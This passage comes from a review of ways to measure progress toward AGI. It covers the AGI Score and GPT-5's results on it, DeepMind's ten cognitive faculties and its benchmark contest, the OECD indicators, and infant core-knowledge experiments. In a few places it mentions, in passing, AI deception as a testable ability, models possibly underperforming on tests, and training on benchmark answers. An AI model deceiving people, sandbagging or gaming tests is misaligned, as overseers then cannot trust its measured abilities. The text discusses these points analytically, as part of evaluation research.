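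Planning is worth 1 point, which GPT-5 earned. To earn it, a system must score at least 90% on each of two sets of planning problems. One sample problem is to plan a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The three stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two flight days has to count towards both cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

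Induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples, is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and supplies the missing piece. The authors wrote two private sets of these puzzles, each with a version in pictures and a version described in words. They average a system's percentile on the two sets, compared with people, and award points for each format as follows:

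- below the 50th percentile, 0 points;
- from the 50th to just below the 90th, 1 point;
- at the 90th or above, 2 points.

GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. The published score doesn't show whether the model did better than the average person in both formats, or was excellent in one and below average in the other.

Adaptation is worth 1 point, which GPT-5 didn't earn. The test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without being told whether to go by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. Once the person has found the rule, the examiner changes it without warning, and the person has to notice the change and look for the new rule. Passing requires fewer than 15 errors in total.

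GPT-5's total of 7 includes all 5 points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, where the question supplies the facts needed to answer it. The model got only 2 of the 5 points for induction and adaptation, where it had to discover an unstated rule. The second result is probably more informative, since fluid reasoning is meant to be about coping with novelty.

### Zero for storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Testers must give the system the information in one session and ask about it in a new one, with external tools switched off. Most of the sample tasks involve a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences" or a week's worth.

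The 10 points cover three kinds of memory. Associative memory (4 points) includes matching faces or voices to names after the delay, remembering that a user always wants the Oxford comma, and carrying out a named procedure for cleaning data. Meaningful memory (3 points) includes recalling the plot of a film or a new 3,000-word story, and whether the user mentioned one subject before or after another. Verbatim memory (3 points) includes recalling a phone number, a limerick and the layout of a circuit diagram.

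Most of these tasks have no numerical pass mark, but one of them does. The system sees a set of 10 to 20 words and has to list them after the delay, with both recall and precision of at least 90%:

recall = correct words listed ÷ words in the original set

precision = correct words listed ÷ all words listed

Suppose there were 20 words. A system that lists 19 words, 18 of them correct, has a recall of 18 ÷ 20 = 90% and a precision of 18 ÷ 19 = 95%, so it passes. If it lists 21 words, 18 of them correct, its recall is still 90%, but its precision is 18 ÷ 21 = 86%, so it fails. The precision requirement stops a system from passing by guessing many extra words.

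GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three kinds of memory. These models learn through training, which adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine their output. After release, the weights stay the same, and each new session starts without the text of earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

### How the list differs from CHC theory

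Of the 18 broad CHC abilities in the previous section's table, 13 contribute to the AGI Score, some only partly. The score does not measure the other five separately.

Four of the five omitted abilities are touch, smell, the sense of body position, and physical strength and coordination. The authors left out physical abilities because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. They don't apply this principle very strictly. A system can earn 1 point for moving a pointer quickly with a real or virtual mouse, and 3 points for a natural-sounding voice that responds without long delays.

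Emotional intelligence is the fifth. The authors spread social skills across other abilities, so recognising a facial expression comes under vision, and predicting that cruelty will make people angry comes under common sense.

The list also contains things that CHC theory doesn't single out. The appendices give a related narrow CHC ability for most tasks, but not for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, avoiding hallucinations (confidently stating things that aren't true) or voice quality. These account for 11 of the 100 points. Some are included because of how AI systems fail. For example, a person asked about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened, will usually say they haven't heard of it, whereas a language model may describe the strategy he used to win it. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which require a system to give false answers to fewer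 than 5% of the questions in a set called SimpleQA without searching the internet.

The AGI Score separates storage from retrieval, as the revised CHC list does. The paper's appendices link storage to learning efficiency (Gl) and retrieval to retrieval fluency (Gr).

The AGI Score mainly changes what the two abilities require. A model that can read the symbols in Visual-Auditory Learning, the Woodcock-Johnson test of learning efficiency, could do the test within one session, using what is still in its context. The AGI Score requires the memory to last into a new session, after days' worth of other material. GPT-5's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that it would fail the human test of the same ability. The AGI Score also gives 4 of retrieval's 10 points for accuracy rather than fluency.

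### Capability contortions

AI systems often use a strength to compensate for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it can make a system look more general than it is.

The paper's first example is the long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the window, along with notes on yesterday's work, and the model will answer as if it remembered that work. The paper describes this as using working memory in place of long-term storage. It argues that this approach is inefficient and expensive, that too much text can overload the model's attention, and that it fails on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context. *Continual Learning*, a blog post responding to the paper, similarly argues that earlier information is lost once the window overflows, and that a home robot lacks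 a basic ability if it can't remember which plants it watered last week.

The other example is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. This makes hallucinations less likely, but according to the authors, it also hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

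It is hard to say exactly what counts as a workaround. The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* asks why the paper treats retrieval as a workaround but not chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps before answering. It describes chain of thought as using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, so it would have reasoned this way on some questions.

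The amount of computation can't be the test for a contortion, because chain of thought also uses a lot. The test can't be whether the help comes from outside the model either, because the paper calls relying on a context window a contortion, and the window is part of the model. The paper also treats outside help inconsistently, since it bans search for common-sense questions but allows it for questions about current affairs.

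A better rule would count a workaround only if it does everything the ability does. A notebook is a good substitute for remembering phone numbers but a poor one for learning to ride a bicycle. By this rule, a long context window would count as long-term memory if it worked as well after a month of new experiences as after an hour. The paper's strongest objection is that it works less well after a month.

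If they are right, though, the test doesn't need to ban workarounds, because a system that relies on a bad workaround would fail anyway. Testers could give the system a month's worth of experiences, let it use whatever memory it normally has, and see what it remembers.

Many of the sample tasks are too easy to show whether a system has learned. A system that saved everything to a text file could reproduce a phone number or a limerick perfectly without having learned anything in the intended sense. That is a reason to forbid outside storage, but also a reason to write harder tasks. A tester could check, for example, whether a system gets better at a user's job over several weeks, as a new employee would. Storage alone wouldn't be enough for that, so it would matter less where the system kept its memories.

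### Grading without a fixed test

The AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, illustrate them with examples, and expect people to grade systems by hand using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task. If a system does well on one, graders should also reword the questions or try similar ones, in case its developer trained it on the originals.

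This arrangement prevents developers from training a system on the test answers, because the test doesn't exist yet. But two graders may give the same system different totals. The authors accept this and say that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report whether independent graders agree, and some items, such as whether a voice sounds robotic, leave a lot of room for disagreement. It would be hard to know whether a difference of two or three points between systems was real or due to the graders.

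The authors list several other limitations. The examples are in English, and the cultural ones are mostly American. The general knowledge questions cover only some subjects. Equal weighting is one choice among many, and different weights would change the total. Under the present weights, a system gets as much credit for moving a pointer quickly as for adapting to a changed rule, and twice as much for natural-sounding speech.

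"A Definition of AGI" also warns that the total could mislead. A system might score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, leaving it with a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten scores. Other ways of combining the scores would penalize such a gap more than adding them does.

### Criticism of the tasks

Some of the sample questions may not test what they are meant to. One point for working memory depends on watching a film up to three hours long and answering questions about it. In a GreaterWrong forum thread with the same title as the paper, *A Definition of AGI*, a commenter reports giving the four sample questions to a DeepSeek model that hadn't seen the films and couldn't search for them. The first question is whether the dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than both Rocket Raccoon and Thor. The model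 answered correctly in two of three attempts.

Its other results were less impressive. It failed all three attempts at a question about *Wicked*. A trick question about *Star Wars* confused it until the commenter explained which film was meant. It correctly named Satan as the main character in a scene from *The Adventures of Mark Twain*, but each time said that he squashed a cat instead of a cow.

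The comment concludes that a model with no visual ability could score quite well. The paper partly prevents this by giving no point to systems that can't process the film. But a system that can process it might still answer from plot summaries in its training data, so new or unreleased films would be a better test. The trial had only four questions, with three attempts at each, so it is better evidence of a flaw in these examples than of how often the flaw would change a score.

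The same commenter estimates that about 30% of the paper's problems come from sample exam papers published around 2014, and would expect these to be in the training data several times over. The paper's general remedy for contamination is to reword questions or use similar ones, which helps against memorised answers if graders do it.

The LessWrong post has a more basic objection, about whether the paper is claiming that some AGIs will score 100% or that all of them will. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is much stronger, and the post argues that it is false. It borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which aliens called tines are each about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them exchanging thoughts form a single intelligent person. An AI made of several limited parts might likewise be as intelligent as a human and still fail a test that disables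 some of the parts.

The objection to the stronger claim seems right, and human examples are enough to support it. As with Hawking's paralysis, a deaf, well-educated adult could lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing without being any less intelligent. The score is easier to defend as a sufficient condition, since it would be odd to call a system narrow if it really did everything on the list. The paper's authors do not seem to have published a reply to either post.

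### What later systems would score

Nobody appears to have published a full AGI Score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Jolakoski and colleagues used GPT-5's 2025 scores to represent frontier AI in a mathematical model dated September 2026.

Those scores are almost certainly out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) about 153, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) about 162. But the index can't be converted into an AGI Score, because it doesn't measure the same ten abilities. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so improvements in those abilities would not raise the AGI Score.

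Newer models are most likely to gain points in reasoning. GPT-5 missed 2 points for induction, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did better than its competitors on related abstract visual puzzles.

Adaptation is harder to judge. The paper links it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models from 2026 went wrong in these games. Sorting cards by colour or shape is much simpler, so a model could fail at the games and still pass the card test. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so their failures don't show what the newest systems can do.

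In vision, GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for perception and neither of the 2 for visual reasoning. Later models have probably improved at both, but the scoring rules might hide it. A system gets no points for visual reasoning unless it scores above 80% on each of five tests, which include mentally folding shapes, interpreting charts and reading clock faces.

The 4 points for avoiding hallucinations are even less certain. GPT-5.5 was more likely than its competitors to state wrong answers confidently, though it led them on many other tests.

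The storage score is the least likely to have changed. A system whose weights stay fixed after release, and which can't use outside memory during the test, has nowhere to keep new information between sessions. It would score zero again even if all its other abilities had improved.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, estimates a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Memory storage is worth 10% of the total score, so a system would need at least half of the storage points to reach 95%.

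## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

Google DeepMind had a scale for AGI before it had a list of abilities to measure. In *Levels of AGI*, which appeared in 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rated AI systems on how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks they can do. They compared performance with that of people, in five steps:

- emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better;
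- competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults;
- expert: at least the 90th percentile;
- virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile;
- superhuman: better than everyone.

On this scale the chess program Stockfish was superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only emerging.

Morris and colleagues didn't supply the set of tasks needed to work out a system's percentile. Three of them, including Shane Legg, later co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), which lists ten abilities and describes a procedure for testing them. Its example results compare three hypothetical systems with hypothetical people, and it doesn't score any real system.

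### Eight basic faculties and two composites

Burnell and colleagues call their ten abilities *faculties*. They drew the list from experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, so an ability can qualify even if healthy adults hardly differ on it. Their list includes object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist), which has no factor in CHC theory.

| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its parts |
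|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information | Vision, hearing, text |
| Generation | Producing output | Speech, writing, using a computer, moving a body |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Learning from rewards, from practice, by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Facts, events, skills, things one plans to do |
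| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Planning, resisting habits, switching tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Mathematics, code, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
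| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding people and responding to them | Reading expressions, theory of mind, negotiation |

Learning and memory are hard to test separately, because a system can only remember what it has learned. Burnell and colleagues distinguish them by how they fail. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a new fact but later can't recall it has a memory problem. They also count forgetting as part of memory. An assistant that remembers both the old and new times of a meeting may be less useful than one that has forgotten the old one.

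Text has its own category within perception. People read with their eyes or, in braille, their fingers, whereas a language model receives text directly as data. This is arguably easier, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters in an image. Burnell and colleagues therefore say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

The faculties overlap a good deal. Everyday physics appears both under memory, as knowledge, and under problem solving, as something to reason about. Psychologists often class attention control, and sometimes metacognitive control, as executive functions. The overlap does little harm in a list of things to test, but low scores in two faculties may reflect a single weakness.

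Social cognition includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful. A developer might reasonably train a system not to deceive people. A tester would then have to work out whether the system lacks the ability to deceive or just doesn't use it.

### From metacognition to a test

Each faculty divides into abilities narrow enough to test. Metacognition, for example, has three branches. The first is knowledge about oneself, such as what one knows, how one learns and what one tends to get wrong. The second is monitoring, which includes noticing errors, judging how well one has learned something and remembering where a piece of information came from. The third is control, which means using the first two to correct a mistake or change how one studies.

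Monitoring also includes *confidence calibration*, the ability to estimate how likely one's answer is to be right. A tester can ask a model 100 questions and have it state its confidence in each answer. Suppose it claims 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The gap is 15 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second. Weighted by the number of questions, the average gap is

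(60 × 15 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 9 percentage points

A good test has to measure the gap and also check whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This model got 69 answers right, so it could have reduced the gap to zero by reporting 69% confidence every time, but a user would not have known which answers to trust.

In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, who has built such tests, describes another weakness of asking for a number. The number may be a by-product of training, and even an accurate number may not affect what the model does next. The post instead proposes a betting game in which the model can either answer a question and risk some money or decline to answer.

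Suppose, for example, that a correct answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3, and declining costs nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected gain from answering is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $3 = $4p − $3

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.75, so a model that answers is behaving as if it were at least 75% sure. A tester can vary the size of the loss to find the point at which the model stops answering, then compare that point with how often the model is right.

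As zxsimon points out, the calculation assumes that the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to win as much as possible. A cautious model that turned down good bets would seem less confident than it was. The game is still better than a stated number, because it tests whether the model's confidence influences its decisions.

### What changes from the AGI Score

DeepMind's list treats attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. The AGI Score covers only parts of them. It includes theory of mind, for example, under on-the-spot reasoning. Its closest thing to a metacognition test is the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, since a system that can detect gaps in its knowledge should make up fewer answers. But a system could also earn those points by having more factual knowledge.

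School subjects, by contrast, are less prominent in DeepMind's list than in the AGI Score. DeepMind has no separate faculty for mathematics, which it divides between reasoning and problem solving, or for reading and writing, which it divides mostly between perception and generation. GPT-5 got full marks for both in the AGI Score, so it would probably have looked less advanced on a list that gave them less prominence.

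Speed counts towards the AGI Score but isn't one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a system with a good strategy reaches the answer sooner. But speed also depends on the network and hardware, so a developer can make a model faster by running it on better chips without changing the model itself. They still recommend recording speed on tests of every faculty, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

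They leave out creativity for a different reason. Creativity is hard to score objectively because people disagree about whether a new piece of work is good, and the list already covers some of what it requires, such as knowledge and flexible thinking. They also leave out a system's tendencies, including how willing it is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. These tendencies affect whether the system is safe to use, but a system could have every human ability and still behave badly.

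Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the AGI Score, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. The first criticism seems fair, at least for metacognition and attention. The second also applies to their own paper until someone collects the human results they call for.

### What a system does, and what counts as the system

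DeepMind's list concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. Burnell and colleagues argue that terms like "short-term memory" describe mechanisms in the human brain, so a tester should simply measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. The AGI Score is stricter, because it treats a long context window as a workaround and excludes external tools when testing storage. A product that saves notes between sessions might therefore do well on DeepMind's memory test but score zero on the AGI Score's storage test.

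Burnell and colleagues don't always follow this principle. In their entry on reasoning, they add that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count, but pattern matching is a mechanism. If two systems give the same correct answers to every logic problem, a tester who looks only at results can't say that only one of them is reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues also choose to test the whole system that people use, including its instructions, tools and other software, rather than the model alone. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Results for the model alone would also be weak evidence of how the product performs. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody insists on testing one of them in isolation.

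They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software through which it takes the test, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test mainly measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

Burnell and colleagues say that a human comparison group should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test is still not a good measure of memory, because now the people can search the internet too. Testers could run the same test with and without tools and publish both results. The results with tools would show what the product can do, and the results without them would come closer to showing which abilities the model has. This only works if the tools can be switched off, and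 Burnell and colleagues doubt that will remain practical.

### From test scores to a profile

The procedure has three stages: test the system, test people on the same tasks, and compare the two for each faculty.

In the first stage, each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, and include some that people find easy but AI systems find hard, because a test made up only of difficult exams could miss a system's most surprising failures.

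The second stage requires a large sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want people with the knowledge that adults normally need, much of which comes from school. They don't specify a country, and how common it is to finish secondary school varies widely between countries, so the same rule would select quite different groups depending on where it was applied.

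The sample also makes DeepMind's new percentiles different from those in *Levels of AGI*, which compared systems with adults who have the relevant skill. In most countries, a system that knew a few hundred words of Japanese would outperform nearly everyone in a general sample but rank near the bottom among people who speak Japanese.

In the third stage, the tester calculates the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a *cognitive profile* of ten percentiles, with no overall total. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

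- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness, and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each faculty, and will probably do well in many real-world settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample on anything tested.

They say even the third profile would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample can include the full range of human ability. Whether any of these profiles should count as AGI is a separate question.

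Percentiles work badly for abilities that everyone has. Suppose 1,000 adults take a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, and all get full marks. A system with full marks would outperform none of them, the same number as a system that got every answer wrong. Counting each tie as half a win would put the perfect system at the 50th percentile, but a system that made one mistake would be at zero. The paper gives no rule for ties. If testers averaged this test with harder ones in the same faculty, a system could make up for failing it by doing well in algebra.

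Averaging is the simplest way to get one score for each faculty, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that *item response theory* might be more informative. This family of statistical models estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%. The model allows fair comparisons between test-takers who answered different questions, which average scores don't. But it gives each question a single difficulty, and Burnell and colleagues want questions that are easy for people and hard for machines. A tester would have to check whether one scale of difficulty fits both people and machines.

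Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in each percentile: poor or too similar tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI output. The size of the human sample adds another. If a system is really at the 50th percentile, a random sample of 100 people will place it between about the 40th and 60th in 95% of cases. Two systems a few points apart might easily swap ranks with a different sample.

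Placing a system at the top of the scale requires an especially large sample. A system that is really at the 99th percentile has a 0.99^100 = 37% chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 100. In a sample of 1,000, its chance is less than 1 in 20,000. For a similar reason, Burnell and colleagues are wary of requiring a system to match the best person in the sample. This would be a stronger test, but the best score depends on one person, and its variation between samples is hard to estimate.

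The least certain step is predicting real-world performance from a profile. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle to interact with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. Until then, they don't regard a profile as a substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.

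### The $200,000 contest

DeepMind didn't have enough good tests for its list, so it offered prizes for new ones. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. It had five tracks, one for each of the faculties where they thought existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The two best entries in each track would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each. Entrants had a month to build a test and try it on leading models.

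One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at Eros GenAI. It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the researchers tested eight models from four families with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. It warns that a model may express doubt accurately and then act with unjustified confidence, but it gives no scores to show how often the eight models did this.

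Turn Bench, which zxsimon built with a partner, won a prize for executive functions. It consists of eight simple games. In the four farm games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and spending several turns on a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to change strategy. In the four battle games, the player has three creatures and learns by trial and error which opponents each one is good against. These match-ups or the opponent's behaviour may then change.

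Some leading models did surprisingly badly. In one farm game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called the decision to build it "a critical mistake", but concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In a battle game, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the worse ones. By the time it committed to the best one, the match-ups had reversed, and it didn't explore again.

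These examples show that the tests can reveal more than a win-or-lose score. Claude Haiku noticed its error but didn't act on it, so its problem wasn't error monitoring. But both models are fairly small, and single games can't show how common a mistake is. For the human comparison, five people tried the battle games, and all five found them easy. DeepMind's procedure asks for a large, representative sample.

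Turn Bench also ended many games early to save money. In the farm games, a model was given the win as soon as it switched to the right strategy, because models that switched nearly always went on to win. This shortcut is sensible, but it means the score mostly reflects flexibility and is weaker evidence of whether a model can carry out a long plan.

The post also acknowledges that a model might perform below its ability and that different instructions might produce a better score. Decades of research link human cognitive tests to success at work, but there is very little such research for language models, and zxsimon doesn't claim that Turn Bench predicts performance on real tasks. Burnell and colleagues identify the same gap in their own proposal.

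*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an article on nocode.tech, repeats a complaint from the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written one of the grand-prize entries. The article doesn't name the entry or give evidence. An AI-written test could still be a good one, so it matters more whether the judges checked that the winning tests measure what they are supposed to.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system since then. Its next public benchmark, launched on 24 November, uses 544 prompts to check whether leading models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Even a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The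 benchmark addresses the randomness that Burnell and colleagues worry about, but it doesn't measure the ten faculties separately.

### The OECD's indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its own comparison of AI with human abilities in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge together with learning and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth represents the full human ability.

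The OECD intends the indicators to help governments anticipate how AI will affect work and education, and doesn't use them to declare whether a system is AGI. This helps explain why robots feature so prominently. A government planning for labour market changes needs to know whether machines can stack shelves or care for patients, even if those abilities have little to do with general intelligence.

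The OECD also rated real systems, which DeepMind has not done. Its experts put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are now old, and they rest on expert judgement of the available evidence rather than on a common set of tasks given to both people and machines. Other researchers will therefore find a level harder to check than a percentile, though a minister will find it easier to understand.

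## Core knowledge: what infants appear to understand

Core-knowledge theory is about abilities that nearly everyone has and that CHC theory largely misses. Its best-known proponent is Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who studies infants. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the mind has a small number of separate systems, and they reject two older views. The first, which goes back to Locke and Hume, is that people have a single learning system that picks up whatever regularities they experience. The second, popular in evolutionary psychology, is that the mind is a large collection of mechanisms that evolution shaped for particular jobs.

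### From four systems to six

In 2007 the list had four systems and a possible fifth. Spelke (2013) separated places from geometrical forms, and her book *What Babies Know* (2022) describes six systems. The descriptions in the table follow *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023).

| 2007 | 2022 | What the later system represents |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects | Solid things that hold together and move along continuous paths |
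| Agents | Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently to reach goals |
| Number | Number | The rough sizes of sets, and the results of combining or dividing them |
| Space | Places | Distances and directions in the surroundings |
| | Forms | The shapes and uses of particular kinds of thing, perhaps especially plants |
| Social partners (possible) | Social beings | People who share experiences and form lasting relationships |

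The description of the social system changed the most. In 2007, Spelke and Kinzler described it as a system for telling members of one's own group from outsiders. Their evidence included studies in which three-month-olds looked longer at faces of their own race. But experience affected this preference, since Israeli infants from African families, living in a mostly white society, didn't have it. Spelke now thinks racial attitudes come from perception and learned beliefs, and that the core system applies to people of every race.

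Language isn't on the list, although infants are very good at learning it. Spelke leaves it out because only humans have it, children learn it slowly, and the ability to learn a new language declines with age. Even newborns respond differently to different languages, because they heard speech in the womb.

### The marks of a core system

According to Spelke, a core system appears early in life, exists in other animals, and has the same limits wherever it appears. It works automatically and unconsciously, and it doesn't change as a person grows up.

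The limits of infants' abilities are the most useful evidence of how those abilities work. If infants, monkeys and adults all fail at the same point, they are probably using the same system. Shared successes are weaker evidence, because different systems can reach the same right answer.

Studies of navigation show how this reasoning works. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel showed rats where food was in a rectangular room, disoriented them, and then let them search. The rats used the room's shape but ignored obvious landmarks, such as one white wall in an otherwise black room. As a result, they confused diagonally opposite corners, which have the same shape but which they could have told apart by using the white wall.

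Linda Hermer and Spelke expected human toddlers to do better. They hid a toy in a similar room, disoriented 18-month-olds by turning them around with their eyes closed, and let them look for the toy. The toddlers also ignored brightly coloured walls, although they used such landmarks when they hadn't been disoriented. Adults use both the room's shape and its landmarks. In a room with no landmarks, many adults said they had guessed, even though they had searched only the corners with the right shape.

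If core systems are part of being human, they should also appear in every culture. Spelke and Kinzler cite studies of the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with little formal schooling and no words for exact numbers above three. The Mundurukú compared large sets of things about as accurately as educated French adults did.

Spelke predicts that a system with some of these marks will probably have them all. The evidence varies by system, and she considers it clearest for objects, places and number. The system for forms is the least studied.

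### How to test someone who can't talk

Most experiments on core knowledge rely on the violation-of-expectation method. Infants, like adults, tend to look longer at something that surprises them, so a researcher can use looking time to infer what they expected. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenter shows an infant the same event several times and records how long the infant looks at it each time.
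2. When the infant has lost interest (a process called habituation), the experimenter moves on to the test. A common rule is to wait until looking time has fallen by half.
3. The infant sees a possible event and an impossible one that look as similar as the experimenter can make them. Half the infants see the possible event first.
4. An observer who can't see the events records the infant's looking time.
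5. The researcher compares the average looking times for the two events across all the infants.

Suppose infants look at the impossible event for an average of 30 seconds and at the possible one for 18. The 12-second difference might mean that they noticed the impossibility, or that one event was more attractive to look at. The researcher therefore runs a control version in which both events are possible but look much like the originals. If the difference disappears, the impossibility probably caused the longer looking.

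Spelke (1994) proposed that an infant should be said to know something only if it systematically uses that knowledge to infer things it can't perceive. This is why so many experiments involve hiding an object behind a screen.

### Four experiments

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path, where the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it continued all the way down, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the full swing. They showed no such preference when there was no box in the screen's path.

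Karen Wynn's 1992 study tested infants' understanding of number. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, a hand visibly added a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal one doll or two. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Other infants saw two dolls and then a hand taking one away, and they looked longer when two were left. Wynn concluded that infants can add and subtract small numbers. A simpler explanation is that they keep track of each doll separately and notice, without counting, when one is missing.

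In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when it reached for the other toy, although the hand was making the same movement as before. They had apparently paid more attention to what the person wanted than to where the hand went. They didn't react this way when a rod replaced the hand.

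In a 2002 study, Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser measured crawling instead of looking. An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers while an infant of 10 or 12 months watched. The infants usually crawled to the container with more crackers when the choice was between one and two or between two and three. But they chose at random between two and four, and even between three and six. They seem to have lost track when one container held more than three. Spelke and Kinzler report that adults, too, can follow only three or four separately moving objects at once.

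Infants' knowledge of objects has other gaps. Fei Xu and Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but didn't use the difference to work out how many objects there were. Infants did expect two objects when the objects came out from behind separate screens with a gap between them, since nothing could cross the gap without being seen.

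### The ratio limit

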